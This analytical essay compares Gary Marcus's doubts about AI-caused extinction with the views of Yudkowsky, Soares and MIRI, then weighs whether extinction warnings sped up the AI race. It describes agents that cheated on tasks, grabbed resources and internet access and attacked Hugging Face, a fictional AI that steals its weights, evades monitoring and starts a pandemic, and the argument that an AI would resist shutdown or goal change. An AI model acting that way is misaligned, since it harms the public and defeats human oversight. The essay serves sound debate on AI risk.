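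Kraus considers the comparison with evolution shaky because nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes. He also thinks near-future AI might be capable enough to help with alignment research and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Their reply requires a fairly sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Without that divide, developers may get many chances to learn. Kraus is right that Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a convincing reason to expect such a divide.

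Marcus is closer to Yudkowsky than to Kraus on this. In July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler, Musk proposed to fix the next model by choosing its training data more carefully. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus called the idea of aligning AI through training data alone "a mess". He quoted Yudkowsky's remarks that an alignment plan is terrible if it "relies on the Internet not being stupid", and that the AI industry is decades away from the level of safety and professionalism in the Chernobyl control room on the night the reactor exploded.

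Marcus and MIRI would fix the problem differently, though. Marcus wants systems "cognitively rich enough to represent and reason about moral principles". MIRI would not consider that enough, because an AI can answer every question on an ethics test correctly without having human values. Marcus's proposal might produce a machine that knows what people want, but he would still need a way to make it act on that knowledge.

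### Does it have to want us dead?

In early 2025, Marcus thought extinction very unlikely, partly because he didn't expect actual malice from AI any time soon. He still doubts that machines are trying to take over the world.

But Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume malice. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". People could also be in the way, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the AI off or changes its goal. An AI would therefore have a reason to stop people from doing either, even with no instinct for self-preservation. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and that the first might find it easier to get rid of them than to prepare for whatever they built next.

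This answers the point about malice well. It also makes Marcus's doubts about power-seeking less reassuring, because an AI could seek power as a means to something else. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to the OpenAI agents that broke loose that summer. They describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This doesn't show that the agents were trying to rule anything. But an agent that grabs resources to pass a test is a small example of what MIRI predicted, and it happened sooner than "nor anytime soon" suggests.

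Indifference alone isn't enough to cause extinction. The AI's goal must also be one that keeps demanding more, and the AI must not care even slightly whether people survive. Soares discusses the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, but grants that many are still around because people like them. The horses fit Marcus's position fairly well, since they suffered a catastrophe but not extinction. Soares can answer that horses survived because people cared about them, and that nobody knows how to get an AI to care about us.

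### Could it kill everyone?

Marcus's main objection is that even a superintelligence with a motive would have to kill every last person. He writes that he has "never, ever" seen anyone who warns of extinction deal with this in a sophisticated way. He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are imagining a war between humans and machines. He argues that people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are remarkably resourceful. He thinks even people who made biological weapons at home could eventually be stopped, perhaps after causing a lot of damage.

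Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a route to extinction, in three chapters about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors, which is also their answer to the suggestion that people could simply unplug it. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

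Marcus's three traits would help more at some stages than at others. Genetic diversity helps in a pandemic, because some people may be resistant. Living far apart helps against anything that has to spread, and resourcefulness helps if there is time to adapt. None would help much once machines have taken over the land and the sunlight. So Marcus's argument is strongest early on, when an AI would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on Sable surviving that period.

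Kraus thinks superintelligence might not kill everyone. Better security could keep an AI from stealing its weights or getting into a laboratory, and cheap language models could monitor its messages for signs of plotting. Inventing the tiny factories could be hard, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Other AIs might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on their side. This returns the argument to alignment, but some of the AIs could be useful even if alignment were imperfect.

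A more general reply to Marcus uses an analogy with chess. A beginner who plays Stockfish can't predict which moves will beat her, but she can be confident that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a superintelligence to find strategies that nobody can foresee, and they compare humanity's position to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". If they are right, it is unreasonable to demand that they describe the superintelligence's winning plan in advance.

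The chess comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands to know every move a superintelligence would make, but chess players start with equal forces. A grandmaster who started a queen ahead would expect to beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with nearly all the factories, mines and armies. The cavalry comparison has a similar problem, because the modern army brings weapons that took nearly two centuries of industry to develop. An officer who travelled back to 1825 with only her knowledge would need years and a lot of help before she could beat anyone. A superintelligence might need far less time, though nobody knows how much less, since it could think much faster and could pay or deceive people to do physical work for it.

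Humanity could also lose a war with a superintelligence without dying out. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues separately for extinction, on the grounds that most of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead to a world in which people can't live, so not knowing its exact goal is no reason for optimism. This is a decent reason to expect the worst from a superintelligence that has already won, but not to think that it would win.

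Marcus has not been consistent about what would persuade him. In 2023 he complained that extinction scenarios were not concrete, but *AI 2027* was concrete, and he gave it almost no chance because so many things had to happen. He can't ask for a detailed scenario and then treat every detail as a reason to doubt it. He could fairly ask for a mechanism instead, since someone should be able to explain how an AI would get past the people who control its electricity without predicting when it would happen.

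Events have since tested parts of the Sable story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start of the story. Claude has now helped to prove it and no takeover has followed, so that level of mathematical ability isn't enough by itself to cause one. Kraus also thought it unrealistic that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing and that investigators would blame its hacking on people. The Hugging Face attack supports him only in part. The public knew within weeks that AI agents were responsible, but OpenAI's monitoring was very weak.

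Even if Marcus is right about extinction, that is only limited reassurance. He would be right if a few million people survived in remote places, but those survivors might have permanently lost control of the future. That would still be an existential catastrophe, and living far apart would do little to prevent it.

### From "vanishingly unlikely" to 3%

When Jammot asked about extinction in 2023, Marcus said "I don't know." He was more definite in May 2025, in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) presents the question as whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%. Marcus later recalled thinking that catastrophe was likely but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely".

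Two months later he was "at maybe 3%". He had changed his estimate because of Musk, not because he had become convinced that AI was about to turn malicious or that LLMs were close to AGI. In 2014 Musk had warned that building AI was like summoning a demon. At the unveiling of Grok 4 on 9 July, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

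Marcus listed eleven things that might together "really screw up the planet". Nine describe a person: worldwide reach, influence over information, devoted followers, leverage over governments, people on the ground in many countries, an appetite for military contracts, impulsiveness, contempt for norms, and malice or at least reckless indifference. The other two are a powerful AI that is "not necessarily very smart" and poor control over that AI. He thought Musk fitted the description. Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots, xAI seemed to be handling alignment by trial and error, and the US Defense Department had just begun using Grok.

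This is the argument about access from *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, except that a particular person now provides the access. It also explains why Marcus could raise his estimate without changing his mind about machines. In May he had relied on the absence of malice and on people's ability to stop a disaster. With a reckless owner, a disaster doesn't require malice, and the owner may use political influence to keep others from intervening. Marcus thus accepts that indifference can be enough to cause a disaster, at least when it is a human's indifference.

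But Marcus doesn't explain how this would kill everyone. He mentions drones and nuclear weapons under the command of LLMs, yet he also says that Grok is hardly smart enough to plan world domination and that Musk has almost no chance of getting his robots out this decade. How widely people were dispersed hadn't changed between May and July. By the end of the essay he is warning of "significant harm to the world", which is much less than extinction. Grok's failures are good evidence that xAI had poor control of its model, but they do little to justify more than tripling an estimate of extinction risk.

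Other people's estimates are much higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares stopped adding to his retirement account a decade ago and thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments not intervening.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
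|---|---|---|
| Marcus, July 2025 | "maybe 3%" | p(doom), with no deadline |
| Shapira, May 2025 | about 50% | p(doom) |
| Soares, October 2026 | over 50% | humanity has less than ten years left |
| MIRI's research leadership | upward of 90% | extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall argues that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to extinction, an objection that also applies to Marcus's 3%. He agrees with Marcus that most of the AI insiders who warn of extinction know little about the fields they expect it to come from.

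In September 2026 Marcus called the end-of-the-world scenarios "absurd". That is an odd word for something he gives a 3% chance, although he was answering a claim about the next five years and his estimate had no deadline. Gowers is still too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because so much is at stake. He calculates that reducing the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 3% chance of extinction means about 250 million expected deaths, roughly as many as Marcus thinks a nuclear war would cause.

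## Do extinction warnings help? The dispute with effective altruists

Even a 3% risk of extinction is worth warning people about, provided the warnings do some good. Marcus thinks they have mostly done harm.

### Effective altruists and "Doomers"

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded effective altruism. Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that some members then took up longtermism, the idea that preventing existential risks should come before short-term causes. The biggest donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation's partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has funded alignment research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI policy fellows in Congress and federal departments. In Talking Points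 Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall observes that effective altruists and people with similar ideas are everywhere, both among those building AI and among those warning about it.

Marcus usually criticizes a group slightly different from effective altruists. In his September 2026 post he complains about "Doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI is likely to kill everyone, and in his critique of *AI 2027* he complains about "AI safety people". Hinton warns of extinction but doesn't belong to the effective altruism movement, and many effective altruists work on malaria or animal welfare. Marcus's list of the Doomers' publicity successes even includes the pause letter, which he signed. His complaint applies to effective altruists mainly because they funded so much of the work on AI risk.

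### How a warning could speed up a race

In his 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, Marcus argued that such a scenario could speed up the AI race. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic want investors to believe AGI is imminent, and that a vivid story from outsiders supports that belief and distracts from the flaws in the companies' own case. He added that a story about conflict between the US and China frightens hawks in both countries, who then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. He concluded that AI safety people often end up "functioning as a marketing department for OpenAI".

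By September 2026 Marcus was making a much bigger claim, that a decade of "Doomer" talk had, on net, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that venture capitalists put in billions more every time somebody screamed that AI would kill us all. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He added that the safety work Doomers sponsored has not produced a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem".

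The computer scientist Timnit Gebru blamed effective altruism for a race before Marcus did. In December 2022, she wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) that the movement's ideology was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

Marcus put the Doomers' funding at close to a billion dollars, if not more, which is probably too low. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the organisations concerned, had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors by November 2025, according to Roytburg. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists grants that add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Those totals are rough, because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice. They also include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which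 is not a Doomer organisation. Much of the money goes to technical research, so the totals overstate spending on warnings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked at OpenAI for more than two years before moving to Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote in a thread that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tended to play this down in public. The thread drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

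Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then said Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that hours before Coxon's thread, OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark had asked publicly, for the first time, whether things were moving too fast.

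Many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or fear marketing weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Hostility also came from the government's side. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes a post from an account linked to the US Department of War that showed President Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

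Marcus at first said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but gave a plausible and disconcerting account of how people at the two companies think. The next day he defended Coxon against what he called an attempt at character assassination, apparently from the right. People had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus also accepted that the fears were sincere, at least at some companies, and was terrified that people who held them had found reasons to keep building.

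If the fears are sincere, the warnings are unlikely to be a marketing stunt. Alexander (2026) adds more evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, and Coxon probably gave up millions too.

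This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. But it does little to rebut Marcus's argument, which is about the effects of the warnings. An investor who hears an honest engineer say that a product may soon outthink humanity can still buy shares in it.

### What did the warnings cause?

The best evidence for Marcus comes from the early history of the companies. Ball (2025) reports in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Amodei was worried about an arms race in 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, and later co-founded one of its main rivals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. But he also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according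 to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

People who feared superintelligence helped to found or fund three of the companies now trying to build it. The people, the decisions and some of the money are known, so the evidence is much more than a coincidence of dates. But it can't show that there would have been no race without these people. Google had the money and the researchers, and its staff published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

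Commercial motives were strong too. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired in 2017, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. In a new book, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that the race could be stopped but that business interests stand in the way.

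Safety research may have sped up AI development more than the warnings did. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who at one point made up OpenAI's whole safety team, helped develop training from human feedback, which later helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. So Marcus is a little unfair to suggest that the work led nowhere, although the result supports his complaint about side effects. He is right that the core problem remains unsolved, and Hubinger agrees. The hybrid systems that Marcus prefers haven't solved it either.

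His claim about investors is harder to support. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed in November, after September's alarm, at a record $1.5 trillion. Evidently the warnings didn't frighten buyers away. But if each warning brought in billions, one would not expect AI shares to fall steeply before the listing, as they did, or Anthropic to list below the $2 trillion that Axios had mentioned as a possible value during the alarm. OpenAI also published its Navier–Stokes solution the same week as Coxon's thread. A machine that solves a famous problem is a better reason to invest than an engineer's fear of it, and nobody has separated the two effects.

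The evidence on China is even weaker. Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that the scenario changed any decision in the White House. The US had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two and a half years before the scenario came out. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and one of the loudest advocates of racing China, despises the warnings.

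Sacks blames them for the opposite effect. In November 2025 he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent its money turning Americans against AI. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the US, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Marcus says the same campaign made the AI companies rich. Both could be partly right, since voters and investors may react differently to the same warning. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction. Axios also reported that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before September. The timing of the polls and funding rounds doesn't show that the campaign influenced either.

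People who warn of extinction have to meet that standard too when they take credit for putting regulation on the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". By early December, according to the newsletter *Transformer*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. The timing fits the advocates' account, but lawmakers had also just learned about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site, which are reason enough to regulate AI agents. A hacked statistics website wouldn't lead anyone to propose banning superintelligence, however, so the warnings very probably contributed to that proposal, though perhaps years of them mattered more than Coxon did.

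Money has begun to flow from AI companies to the people who scrutinise them. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic's seven founders have since promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety, but organisations that hope for a share have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

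That helps Marcus's argument about concentrated power, even if the warnings never helped companies sell shares. Some opponents of superintelligence have reached a similar view. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take the lead from a movement he considers too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

### What Marcus would do instead

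Marcus wants governments to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause now, and to back that liability with regulation. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his complaint that the companies expect the public to absorb the damage from disinformation and voice-clone scams "without them paying a nickel". At the Senate hearing in 2023, he also asked for independent scientists to examine systems before their wide release. He does not think more legislation is enough. In a May 2026 commentary for *Fortune*, he, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques complained that the country had 1,200 AI bills but no good way to judge them.

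For the longer term, he has argued since 2017 for an international research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund. He returned to the comparison in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). His critique of *AI 2027* describes a global AI safety project that would include China and look for new, more transparent kinds of AI instead of trying to align black-box language models.

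Such a project would address his worry about rivalry better than another warning. But physicists at CERN share results that have little military value, whereas governments may see advanced AI as a weapon. A new laboratory would also take years to build and wouldn't slow down private companies in the meantime, so Marcus needs the regulation even if he gets the laboratory.

Many people who warn of extinction also want regulation. In 2024 Marcus and Hinton both supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its co-sponsors included an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. The governor vetoed the bill. Marcus also shares the aim of the *AI 2027* team. He called their cause "noble" and understands why they want to slow the race.

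Marcus finds it harder to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt. Ball reports that they would have nuclear powers monitor AI research and attack countries that broke the ban. Ball thinks this could start a war that would itself wipe out humanity. Any workable halt would need China's cooperation, as would the laboratory Marcus proposes. But most of Marcus's rules would apply to products that companies release, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop companies from building more powerful systems.
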